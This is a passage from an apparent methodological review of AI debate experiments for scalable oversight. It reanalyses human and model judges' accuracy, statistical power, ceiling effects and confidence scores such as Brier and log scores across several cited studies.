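Some of these judges may have been less wrong than their scores suggest, because no domain experts checked the statements. One of the general claims counted as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed person might reject that, arguing that printed tissue is not a working organ.

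In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with a false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one. Carro and colleagues observe that debate helped the false-belief judges considerably more, but they note that these judges had more room to improve and that neither change is statistically significant after correction. The room to improve probably explains most of the contrast, because both groups corrected about the same share of their initial errors. False-belief judges corrected 13 of 36 (36%), and true-belief judges corrected 6 of 18 (33%).

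The pooled debate groups make the picture less flattering to debate.

| General belief | Judges | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 143 | 28.0% | 44.1% | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| True | 181 | 64.6% | 70.2% | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |

False-belief judges gained 16 points, but they switched from right answers to wrong ones almost as readily as from wrong to right. If most of them had answered at random, the result could have been nearly the same. True-belief judges gained less than 6 points, but their changes clearly favoured the correct answer. A reader who compared only percentage points would conclude that debate helped false-belief judges most, although the evidence that it helped at all is weakest for that group.

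On a more charitable reading, judges may drift towards whatever fits their general belief, which would help true-belief judges and hold back the others. One way to cancel out that drift is to subtract the share of right answers abandoned from the share of errors corrected in each group, then average the two results. The average is about 15 points, with an interval from 5 to 26, so debate still seems to move judges towards the truth. This assumes that the drift is equally strong in both groups, which nobody has tested.

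### Three judges voting

Carro and colleagues also reanalysed the debate judgments as group decisions. They formed 72 artificial groups of three people who had read a debate on the same question, and took each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% (p = .028). When they weighted the votes by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest in their human experiments.

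The larger gain doesn't mean that people in groups learned more from the debates, since they had read them alone. It follows from how majority votes work. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Near 50%, this formula turns each extra point of individual accuracy into about 1.5 points of group accuracy. The 216 people in these groups gained 13 points individually, so their groups should have gained about 19.5 points, and they gained 19.4. Weighting by confidence made two more groups correct before the debate and two more correct after it, which left the gain unchanged.

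Voting magnifies the gain but doesn't get more statistical power from the same judges, because it replaces 216 individual decisions with 72 group decisions. It is useful in practice if most judges are right more than half of the time. Below 50% it lowers accuracy, and before the debate these groups were slightly less accurate than their own members.

Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. After people talked it over in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and only 13 of 127 judges changed their answer. Among the 105 people who discussed it with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither result is near a ceiling. The interval for the change in the human discussions runs from about −6 to +5 points, so a gain of 10 points, like the one from the debate itself, would very likely have shown up.

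### What the power analysis assumed

Before collecting data, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants for 80% power to detect an interaction between the protocol and the judge's prior belief. This meant 20 participants for each combination of five protocols and two beliefs. They assumed a linear model and a medium effect of f = 0.25, where f is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

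For a verdict scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the standard deviation near 50% accuracy is 0.5, so an f of 0.25 means effects with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With two equal groups, that would be a difference of 25 points, such as 50% against 75%. For the planned interaction to reach an f of 0.25, the accuracy gap between true-belief and false-belief judges would have to vary across protocols with a standard deviation of 25 points. In the final results, that gap was between 22 and 29 points in all five conditions.

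A linear model is a tolerable approximation for right-or-wrong outcomes here, since the variance of a verdict hardly changes between 40% and 60% accuracy. It is less accurate for a group that scores 20%. The effect size is the more serious problem, because an effect that is medium by convention is very large for judge accuracy. In the human experiments described so far, debate's largest advantage over consultancy was about 15 points, and that was in one subgroup.

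The study recruited far more judges than the minimum but spread them over five conditions. With 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy, it had 80% power only to detect a difference of about 21 points or more in final accuracy. If the true difference is the 8.9 points observed, a study would need about 500 judges in each protocol to detect it reliably. The before-and-after comparison needs far fewer judges, which is why it could show an effect of debate when the comparison with consultancy couldn't.

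## Experiments with language models as judges

Language models cost less than human judges, so experiments can collect enough of their judgments to detect gains that most human studies would miss. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a model judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters had trained to win than when they had only learned to imitate example debates (p < 0.000001). At around 75% accuracy, detecting a gain of that size takes about 1,800 judgments per group. Of the human experiments described so far, only the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues had that many.

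A model judge can also answer the same questions in every condition without remembering the story from an earlier one. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges were right 54% of the time with consultancy and 76% with debate, a difference of 22 points. For human judges the difference was 10 points. Part of the gap between these two differences comes from the percentage scale, because human judges were already more accurate with consultancy. Measured in d, the advantage of debate was 0.61 for models and 0.40 for humans, so debate still helped the models more, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of about 2.

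Unless a study is named as the source, the sample sizes, margins and values of d in this section are calculated with the earlier formulas, assuming that judgments are independent.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison, using models that are now well out of date. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and up to four models judged the debates.

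Three of the nine tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the answer. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These tasks used exam questions, school mathematics, logic problems, common misconceptions and the ordinary form of GPQA. The ninth used college-level questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge.

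A single task with 128 questions has too few to reliably detect small differences between two conditions. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, and pooling the five fully visible tasks reduces it to about 5. Using the same questions in both conditions narrows these margins somewhat, but making more calls to the same model doesn't add questions. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls in total and still ran their significance tests on whole types of task. The table gives their results for debate against the unaided baseline.

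| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Everything visible, no images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better than unaided | Worse than unaided |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse than unaided |

Gemma 7B had the most room to improve because it was the least accurate judge overall, but debate didn't help it on either kind of task, so headroom didn't determine which judges gained most. Gemma 7B did best when it could read the article itself, which suggests that it could use a text but couldn't use the debaters' arguments about it.

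Differences in information explain the pattern better than differences in skill. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no disadvantage in skill. Debate improved its accuracy when the debaters had read something it hadn't, and reduced its accuracy when it could see everything. A ceiling effect could explain the lack of a gain in the second case, but not a loss.

The two middle judges are the best guide to whether debate helps when the debaters are more skilled but have no private information. The evidence from them is weak. A p-value of 0.037 for one of four judges wouldn't be significant after correction for multiple tests, and the difference between 0.037 and 0.1 doesn't show that GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 differ. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate gave such judges a small benefit or none. On the image questions, the difference between debate and unaided answers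 wasn't significant either (p = 0.11).

The two kinds of task also differ in baseline, because a judge who can't see the text will usually start lower. The two versions of GPQA avoid this problem because an unaided judge sees the same question and options in both. The starting accuracy should therefore be the same, and any difference in the gain must come from the explanation the debaters have. A larger experiment using such pairs could almost completely separate the effect of headroom from the effect of the debaters' information.

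Debater skill mattered mainly on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave five debaters Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. On the hidden-text tasks, verdicts were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On the fully visible tasks, both the ratings and the verdicts varied less, perhaps because a judge that can see the whole problem relies less on the debaters.

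Several other changes had no significant effect, including using one round instead of three. Letting the debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts raised their ratings but not the judge's accuracy. A ceiling is a poor explanation for these null results on the hidden-text tasks, because every judge scored higher when it could read the article.

### When debaters have little to add

Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate on other datasets without hidden text. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did no better than letting the judge answer directly, but the judge was the same model as the debaters. This was a weak test of supervision because the judge presumably had most of the same information as the debaters.

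A low baseline would not have changed this. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 10% of a set of very hard two-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 55%. The debaters know 20%. Even if debate passes on everything they know, the judge's accuracy rises only to 60%, a gain of 5 points out of the 45 between the baseline and 100%. On hard questions without a hidden text, the debaters' own accuracy is therefore a better upper reference point than 100%.

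The opposite problem arises when debaters are usually right. Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent argues for the other answer. They compared it with open consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the answer it prefers. On the fully visible tasks without images, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time.

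Judges believed the open consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they were much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same when this happens. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 30% to 50% when the model is wrong and lowers it from 90% to 86% when the model is right. If the model is right 84% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 80.4% to 80.2%. A study that reported only overall accuracy would therefore miss a large improvement for a developer who mainly wants to catch errors.

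### Two judges that started at 85%

Carro and colleagues asked eight models to judge the same kind of scientific and technological claims that their human participants had judged. The debaters were again Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the judges, tested without any instruction about what to believe, started at almost the same accuracy, but one became more accurate and the other less.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | Change in d | Change in errors |
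|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | +5.6 (p = .044) | +0.27 | −37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 (p = .068) | −0.24 | +43% |

Headroom can't explain the contrast, because both judges had the same amount. Debater skill can't either, since the same model argued in front of both. Chance is possible but not very likely. The two p-values imply that the two judges' changes in accuracy differ by about 12 points, with an interval from roughly 3 to 21. The most plausible explanation is that the two models respond differently to arguments, which unaided accuracy doesn't measure.

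GPT-5.2 gained fewer percentage points than the 324 people who read a debate in the same study, who improved by about 10 points from 48.5%. But the people's gain in d was 0.26, practically the same as GPT-5.2's, and their errors fell by only 20%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and gives weaker models no comparable benefit in most settings. For GPT-5.2, that contrast depends on measuring gains in percentage points, but it holds on any measure for Claude Sonnet 4, which got worse.

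The ceiling limits gains more when a judge starts slightly higher. If a hypothetical judge started at 93% and gained the same 0.27 in d, its accuracy would rise only 3 points, to 96%, although its errors would fall by 43%. On 198 questions, the sample size that GPT-5.2's percentages suggest, that is a net gain of six correct verdicts. A standard paired test would find the gain significant if six wrong verdicts became right and none became wrong (p = 0.03), but not if seven became right and one became wrong (p = 0.07). A reader who saw a significant 5.6-point gain for one judge and a non-significant 3-point gain for the other could easily conclude that debate helped only the first, even though it removed a larger share of the second judge's errors.

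Pairing mattered even for GPT-5.2. If its two scores had come from separate sets of 198 questions, the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.09.

### An average of 50% made of two extremes

In other experiments, Carro and colleagues gave about half of the model judges a true general belief about the topic and the rest a false one. Balancing the groups this way keeps average accuracy away from the ceiling, but individual judges can still be close to it.

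Suppose judges with the true belief start at 90% accuracy and judges with the false belief start at 10%. The average is 50%, which seems like an ideal baseline. If debate adds 0.5 to d for every judge, the first group rises to 96.3% and the second to 21.7%, an average gain of 9 points. Judges who all started at 50% would have gained 19 points from the same improvement.

The mixture also affects the required sample size. A study that drew judges at random from both groups and compared only the overall averages would need about 480 judgments per condition to detect the 9-point gain. Comparing judges with others in the same group would reduce that to about 190, because verdicts vary little within a group that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A study whose judges all started at 50% would need 100.

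An unchanged average is just as ambiguous. If every judge in the example answered half of the questions at random, the groups would move to 70% and 30%, but the average would still be 50%. Separate results for each group would show the change.

### Judges that approve too much

Most debate experiments assign one debater the right answer. Elasky and Nakasako instead let the debaters write their own solutions to programming tasks and to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The judge could rule that both solutions were right, only one was, or neither was. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by the stronger Qwen3-8B.

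Verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Showing the judge only the solutions, without arguments, worked at least as well in nearly every condition. Any gain over the judge solving the task alone came from seeing a stronger model's answer.

A ceiling partly explains why debate produced so few gains. When GPT-5-mini wrote two solutions to a programming task, both were right in 82% of rounds. A judge that approved everything without reading it would have judged both solutions correctly in those rounds, so the practical chance level was far above 50%. Elasky and Nakasako make a similar point about saturation and consider ARC-AGI, where both solutions were right in 44% of rounds, the more informative test.

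The ceiling doesn't explain why debate did harm. On the programming tasks with two solutions, GPT-5-nano approved wrong solutions 30% of the time with no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections assumes one of them must be right. The two-choice experiments can't detect this mistake, because one debater is always right in them.

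These results suggest that judge skill matters more than debater skill, though better arguments did help on the harder task. When GPT-5-mini wrote one ARC-AGI solution and a critic challenged it, choosing the best of four drafts for each speech raised accuracy with debate from 72.6% to 80.1%. Accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%, and this was the only case where debate beat consultancy. On programming, the same selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate for both model families in the single-solution setup. This difference between tasks is consistent with a ceiling effect, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

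Faulty questions had also lowered the ceiling. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 original programming tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing the dataset raised verdict accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than any difference between debate and consultancy on two-choice questions in the human studies. Debates had often exposed these faults, but verdict accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.

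### When a critic helps the judge

A later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found gains with a similar design. A strong model proposed an answer, and a copy of that model acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

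They scored verdicts by macro-F1 because a judge that approves every answer can have high accuracy when most answers are correct. The F1 for "correct" combines the share of the judge's "correct" labels that are right with the share of correct answers that it labels "correct". Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "incorrect". If 74% of answers are correct, a judge that always approves has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 43%.

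The same improvement in judging can raise macro-F1 by more points than accuracy. If that judge instead approved 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, reducing its approval of wrong answers to 40% would raise accuracy by 2.6 points and macro-F1 by 4.6. The macro-F1 gains below therefore look larger than they would in the accuracy tables of other studies.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate in macro-F1 |
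|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

Of the first three code judges, only the one that solved the most problems alone gained from debate, so a low starting point isn't enough for debate to help. The difference between debater and judge doesn't explain the result either, since it was about 9 points in the pair with the large gain and 9 and 13 points in the other two.

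Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor was the critic's advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic was clearly better at this than a judge who saw the answer without arguments in the three pairs that gained, and about equal in the other two. A critic that recognises errors no better than the judge can add little, however many errors the judge makes. The critic's own score therefore serves as an upper reference for tasks without a hidden text, although a judge could exceed it by combining the critic's signal with its own.

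The judge also had to check what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a task in which a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The proposed code rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the code. With one, the judge learned that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, worked through n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the code.

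In another task, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the code handled that case separately. When this judge reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own in 82% of cases with consultancy but only 31% with debate. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 67% and 53%. The judges that gained from debate did some checking of their own in at least 91% of cases with a critic present.

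So a ceiling on accuracy does not explain either null result. The gpt-oss result is also fairly precise. Its p-value of 0.23 implies an interval from about −1 to +4 points, which excludes gains near the 14 points found elsewhere. The logic results are less precise because they come from only 120 puzzles.

Debate's lead over consultancy for Qwen3.5-122B came partly from a judge prompt that lowered accuracy in consultancy. With a simpler prompt, the lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points but was still significant. Elasky and colleagues explain that the original prompt had encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject too many correct answers in consultancy.

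Rebuttals made little difference. In the pairs that gained, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as when they also saw the rebuttals. Rebuttals therefore changed at most 6% of verdicts and couldn't have raised accuracy by more than 6 points. This is a much stronger null result than a non-significant difference between two separate groups of judges, but it applies only to debaters not trained for later rounds.

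### Whether judges need a minimum capability

Elasky and colleagues describe the role of judge capability differently in their post and their paper. In the post, they say that debate helped when the weak judge was "above a capabilities threshold". In the paper, they say that raw judge capability doesn't predict which critic-judge pairs gain, but the difference between critic and judge as classifiers does. They added the post's stronger summary after readers said the original undersold the results.

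The paper's version is better supported. Nobody measured a threshold or tested the same debater with increasingly capable judges. The three pairs that gained were also the three most capable, but that would happen one time in ten even if capability had no effect on the gains. The two conditions could also be consequences of capability. Stronger judges checked more, and they happened to be paired with critics that classified answers better than the judges did.

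Other results are consistent with judges needing a minimum level of skill to benefit from debate, but they don't establish it. Gemma 7B gained nothing from Kenton and colleagues' debates, and Qwen3-4B did not benefit in either of the studies of code and logic. But Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of Carro and colleagues' claims before it read any arguments, and debate seems to have lowered its accuracy. If a threshold exists, general knowledge of the subject isn't a good measure of whether a judge has reached it. A direct test would give the same transcripts to at least ten judges of increasing skill, with questions hard enough that none of them scores near the ceiling.

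### What model judges can't show about people

Models and people differ in starting accuracy as well as in how they respond to debate. Carro and colleagues call their model judges weaker because they scored below the debater on standard benchmarks, but these judges could still start out much more accurate than the human participants. Before the debate, GPT-5.2 answered correctly far more often than people who started near 50%, so its result is weak evidence of how debate affects someone who doesn't know the subject.

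In Khan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people outperformed model judges in every protocol, with a gap of 12 points in debate. A null result with a model judge can therefore reflect a weakness that people don't share. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training prepares models better for answering direct questions than for judging debates, because most user queries and benchmark items are direct questions. This would make debate look worse against the unaided baseline than it might with a human judge or a model trained to judge.

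Model judges also have distinctive biases. Kenton and colleagues' judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debate than in other protocols. The two Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they preferred text from their own model family. Randomising the order of the answers removes position bias from the average but leaves noise that can hide a gain, and it does not correct any preference for a model family.

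A large number of model decisions can also make a sample look broader than it is. Carro and colleagues' 75,000 model decisions came from eight models, while their 507 human decisions came from 507 people. Collecting more decisions from each model makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't reveal how much the effect of debate varies across a population of judges. Debate raised the accuracy of human groups by about 19 points but produced no significant gain in group accuracy for panels of three to seven model judges. A model instructed to hold a false belief also may not behave like a person who has held one for years.

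## Confidence and calibration: the same judgments scored a second way

Judges in many of these experiments stated their confidence in each verdict. When a debate moves a judge from 70% to 95% confidence in an answer the judge had already chosen, a score based on confidence changes but accuracy doesn't. That makes such a score an obvious measure to try when accuracy is close to its ceiling, though confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to the truth.

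Figures below without a named source come from the formulas in the text and treat judgments as independent.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a judge places on an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A judge who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, and its best value is 0. A judge who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −1. Both are proper scoring rules, so judges do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

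Anna and Ben, two invented judges, each get 80 of 100 questions right. Anna reports 95% confidence in every verdict. Ben reports 90% confidence in 60 verdicts, of which 54 are right, and 65% in the other 40, of which 26 are right.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.015 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.1825 | 0.145 |
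| Log score | −0.92 | −0.66 |

The three rows below accuracy add up to the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right at that confidence level, averaged over all verdicts. Anna always says 95% and is right 80% of the time, so her calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225. Resolution measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Ben is right more often when he says 90% than when he says 65%, and the squared differences between his accuracy in each group and his overall accuracy average 0.015. Anna never varies her confidence, so her resolution is zero. Base-rate uncertainty is accuracy multiplied by the error rate, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a judge who is right 80% of the time.

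A judge's Brier score can improve through changes in confidence alone, even if the judge is right just as often. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both options rather than just one, which doubles every score, so Brier scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

### Why calibration can't replace accuracy

A judge who flips a coin on every question and always reports 50% confidence has no calibration error, because half of the verdicts are right. But the verdicts are uninformative. The judge's Brier score of 0.25 reflects this, while a calibration measure alone would rank the judge above Anna.

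Michael and colleagues found something similar in a real experiment. When they calculated calibration error over all the confidence levels that judges stated during a session, debates between AI systems had the lowest error. They attribute this to the many confidence levels between 50% and 60% in those debates; judges who have learned little are well calibrated if they report low confidence.

Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bands of confidence, here 10 points wide. It takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, then averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of verdicts. For judges' final verdicts, it was 0.11 in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy.

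In a small sample, this measure is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated judge. Chance pushes accuracy above the stated confidence in some bands and below it in others, and these gaps don't cancel because the measure uses their absolute values. If such a judge spread 96 verdicts evenly over the five bands from 50% to 100%, the expected result would be about 0.07, and with 154 verdicts it would be about 0.06. Michael and colleagues had 96 consultancies and 154 human debates, so sample size alone could explain about 0.015 of the 0.06 difference between the two protocols. Researchers can check for this by simulating perfectly calibrated judges with the same number of verdicts. The overall Brier score doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use bands.

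### How much information a right-or-wrong score discards

Suppose judges in the signal detection model could report the exact weight of their evidence, which averages d. Each report would then provide one unit of information about d. A right-or-wrong verdict provides

φ(d)² / [p(1 − p)],

where p is accuracy and φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d. This is the squared slope of the accuracy curve divided by the variance of a verdict, as before. At 50% accuracy it equals 0.159/0.25, or 64% of what the full report would provide.

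| Accuracy | Information kept if the spread is known | Information kept if the spread must be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 54% | 66% |
| 90% | 34% | 62% |
| 95% | 22% | 53% |

The middle column shows why graded confidence is attractive near a ceiling. In the earlier example, where debate adds 0.5 to d, a study that measures accuracy needs 100 judgments per group if judges start at 50% and 253 if they start at 90%. If judges reported their evidence exactly, the study would need 63 in either case.

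But the middle column assumes that researchers know how widely judges' evidence varies, or at least that it varies equally in both conditions. Otherwise, a high average could reflect either strong evidence or a tendency to use more of the scale. If debate also changes how much of the scale judges use, researchers have to estimate the spread separately in each condition. The information in a full report then falls by a factor of 1 + d²/2, which gives the last column. Accuracy keeps more than half of that information at every level shown, and full reports lose most of their extra advantage near the ceiling.

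People also don't report their evidence exactly, and random noise unrelated to the question reduces the advantage of graded scores over accuracy. With a known spread and 50% accuracy, the advantage would disappear if the noise had a standard deviation about three-quarters that of the evidence. At 90% accuracy, the noise would need a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of the evidence. Graded scores are therefore most likely to detect more than accuracy does when judges start with high accuracy and use the scale consistently and in the same way under both protocols.

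### Limits of the scale

Khan and colleagues let human judges choose confidence levels between 5% and 95%. This limits the worst possible log score to about −4.3, but it also creates a new ceiling. Under the signal detection model, a perfectly calibrated judge with 88% accuracy, the level their judges reached, would be at least 95% confident in nearly half of all verdicts. If a better protocol made the judge surer of those verdicts, the scores wouldn't change. A judge with 60% accuracy would almost never reach the cap, but a confidence score also adds less near that accuracy.

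Without a cap, the log score can depend on a few verdicts. A wrong verdict scores −3.3 at 90% confidence and −10 at 99.9%. Michael and colleagues' human judges made about 25 wrong verdicts in 96 consultancies. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% in five of them would lower the average consultancy score by 0.35, which equals debate's lead over consultancy on their score.

The Brier score avoids this because its penalty for a single verdict is at most 1. The tradeoff is that it changes little near certainty. When a judge moves from 95% to 99% on a correct answer, the Brier score falls by only 0.0024, although the odds on that answer rise from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. The score also compresses differences near chance. If a judge's stated confidence always matches its true accuracy, going from 50% to 60% improves the Brier score by 0.01, and going from 80% to 90% improves it by 0.07. Measured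 in d, the second improvement is less than twice as large as the first. Comparing Brier gains on easy and hard questions therefore has the same problem as comparing gains in percentage points.

Overconfidence removes the extra information altogether if it is extreme enough. Anna's Brier score takes only two values, 0.0025 when she is right and 0.9025 when she is wrong, so a significance test on her scores gives the same result as a test on her accuracy. Model judges may come close to this. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, model judges who gave up a minority view during a group discussion had reported an average confidence of 77.8 beforehand, while those who kept theirs had reported 80.8. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only 3 points on a 100-point scale.

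Judges may also understand the numbers differently from the researchers. Rahman and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 100, although a judge who thinks one of two options is only 20% likely should pick the other. In 85 sessions, judges rated their initial confidence at 40 or below. The published percentages imply that 44 of those initial answers (52%) were right. People seem to have used low numbers to mean that they were guessing. If a rating of 20 is treated as a 20% probability, a judge who guessed correctly gets a Brier score of 0.64, instead of the 0.25 they would get for a stated probability of 50%.

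### Accuracy and confidence in the same experiments

Human judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in 74% of consultancies, far above chance. But their average score was −1.24, lower than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

This score is the log score minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue, but the deduction isn't the main reason the score is so low. Consultancies averaged four rounds, so the average deduction is between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on whether the first round counts. Without it, the score would be between −1.09 and −1.04, which is still no better than answering 50% every time. A well-calibrated judge with 74% accuracy would have scored at least −0.83. Before the deduction, the actual judges scored about the same as a judge with 74% accuracy who reports 92% confidence every time.

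Debate averaged −0.89. About 0.07 of its 0.35 lead comes from debates being shorter, and most of the rest remains without the length penalty. Poor calibration also lowered the debate judges' scores. At 84% accuracy they should have scored about −0.63, but they scored roughly −0.78 before the penalty. Michael and colleagues report that judges in every condition were overconfident when they gave a confidence of 90% or more. Below that level, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

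The contrast between accuracy and score is even sharper with the AI experts. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debate and 80% with AI consultancy, but their average scores were −1.20 and −1.16. Without the length penalty, both scores are close to −1, so someone who relied on the judges' stated probabilities, for example to place bets, would have done no better than by assuming 50% on every question.

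Rahman and colleagues also found a larger difference in confidence than in accuracy. The final Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, a difference of 0.104. Accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. If they scored each rating as the probability that the judge's own verdict was right, the base-rate uncertainty in the score's decomposition was 0.210 after debate and 0.240 after consultancy. On that scoring, base-rate uncertainty accounts for 0.03 of the difference, and the remaining 0.07 comes from how judges used their confidence.

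The Brier score mostly measures something that accuracy doesn't. The consultancy judges got about the same Brier score as someone with 60% accuracy who always reports 91% confidence, and the debate judges about the same as someone with 70% accuracy who always reports 85%. Both groups were overconfident, particularly when they reported more than 80% confidence, but hearing an opponent seems to have restrained the debate judges' confidence. This restraint matters if people will act on the judges' confidence, though it may partly reflect the selection of more thoughtful judges for the debates.

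Changes during the session support the same conclusion. Rahman and colleagues counted confidence as positive when the judge was right and negative when the judge was wrong, then compared the totals before and after. Debate raised this measure by about 15 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy raised it by 7 points for sceptics, which wasn't significant, and lowered it by almost 13 points for mainstream judges. Consultancy also raised confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0 against 9.9) among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, a harm that accuracy doesn't measure because their verdicts stayed wrong.

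### A direct test of sensitivity

None of these comparisons shows that a confidence score detects the same effect with fewer judgments. To show that, researchers have to test one hypothesis with both outcomes on the same people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues did this in *Confirmation bias* (2025), in an experiment on checking an AI system's answers, but it involved no debate.

In one study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, and both outcomes were slightly worse with it.

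| Outcome | With the list | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds on the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Change in log-odds on the correct answer | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability placed on the correct answer and the probability placed on the wrong one. If the three outcomes reflect the same effect, these p-values suggest that using final log-odds was equivalent to having about a third more participants, and using the change in log-odds to having about two-thirds more. The theoretical maximum when accuracy is near 75% is equivalent to 85% more participants. The estimates are of the right order of magnitude, but they come from a single non-significant comparison. Among the 67 people in the first wave, where all three differences were significant, final log-odds did no better than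 accuracy (p = 0.029 against 0.027).

A gain of about a third is useful when judges are expensive, but it is much smaller than the three- to fourfold gain the known-spread model predicts between 90% and 95% accuracy. Nobody has run the same test with debate judges in that range.

### When confidence follows the adviser

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, accuracy and the Brier score favoured different conditions. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The model's answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew it was usually right. Before the conversation, half of them read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a one-turn debate.

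People who read the arguments for both sides were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. But reading the arguments made their Brier score worse, at 0.376 against 0.329 (p = 0.006).

Deference seems to explain this. Participants who hadn't read the arguments moved further towards the model's answer, and since the model was right three times in four, this usually improved their scores. Those who had read both sides hedged more, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that the difference in Brier scores might not appear where the model is less reliable.

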